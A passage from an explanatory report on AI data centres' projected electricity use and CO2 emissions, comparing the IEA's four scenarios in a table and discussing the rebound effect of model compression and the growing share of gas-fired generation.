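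Compression reduces emissions when it leads an operator to switch machines off or not buy more. This is most likely when the amount of work is fixed, such as when a hospital transcribes its consultations or an archive translates its collection. During a chip shortage, though, another company will probably buy any chip that the operator doesn't.

### Efficiency in the forecasts

The IEA expects electricity use by all data centres to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. AI-focused data centres would account for about 465 TWh of that, more than three times their 2025 use. Because demand for AI, efficiency gains and supply bottlenecks are all uncertain, the agency publishes four cases:

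- Base is the central forecast.
- High Efficiency assumes the same demand for AI and other digital services as Base, but with smaller models and faster technical progress.
- Lift-Off assumes that companies adopt AI faster and that supply problems ease.
- Headwinds assumes slower adoption and less investment.

The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That works out to 293 g of CO2 per kWh in the Base case. The last column applies the same intensity to every case.

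| Case | 2030 | 2035 | Emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | 942 TWh | 276 million tonnes |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh | 297 million tonnes |
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh | 350 million tonnes |
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh | 480 million tonnes |

These emissions depend heavily on how clean the electricity becomes. At the 2025 world average of 435 g per kWh, the Base case would emit 519 million tonnes. Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, expects much higher emissions than the IEA. He reports that fossil-fuel plants accounted for 51% of the electricity that projects waiting to connect to the US grid could generate in August 2026, up from 26% in August 2024. He also reports that AI's life-cycle emissions may already exceed those of international aviation. Joshi is a critic of the industry, and his totals aren't comparable with the IEA's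 because they count more than electricity. Developers also cancel many of the waiting projects. But the shift towards gas is a good reason to doubt that data centres' electricity will become as clean as the IEA's forecast implies.

In these forecasts, demand affects electricity use more than efficiency does. Electricity use in 2035 is 695 TWh higher in the Lift-Off scenario than in the Headwinds scenario, while it is 180 TWh lower in the High Efficiency scenario than in the Base scenario. Even with the faster efficiency gains, electricity use more than doubles from 2025 to 2035.

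The 180 TWh saved would still equal the electricity used by about 580 training runs the size of Grok 4's, though compression would supply only part of that saving. But the IEA assumes the same demand in both cases, so its estimate leaves out any rebound. If cheaper services led people to use them 18% more, the whole saving would disappear.
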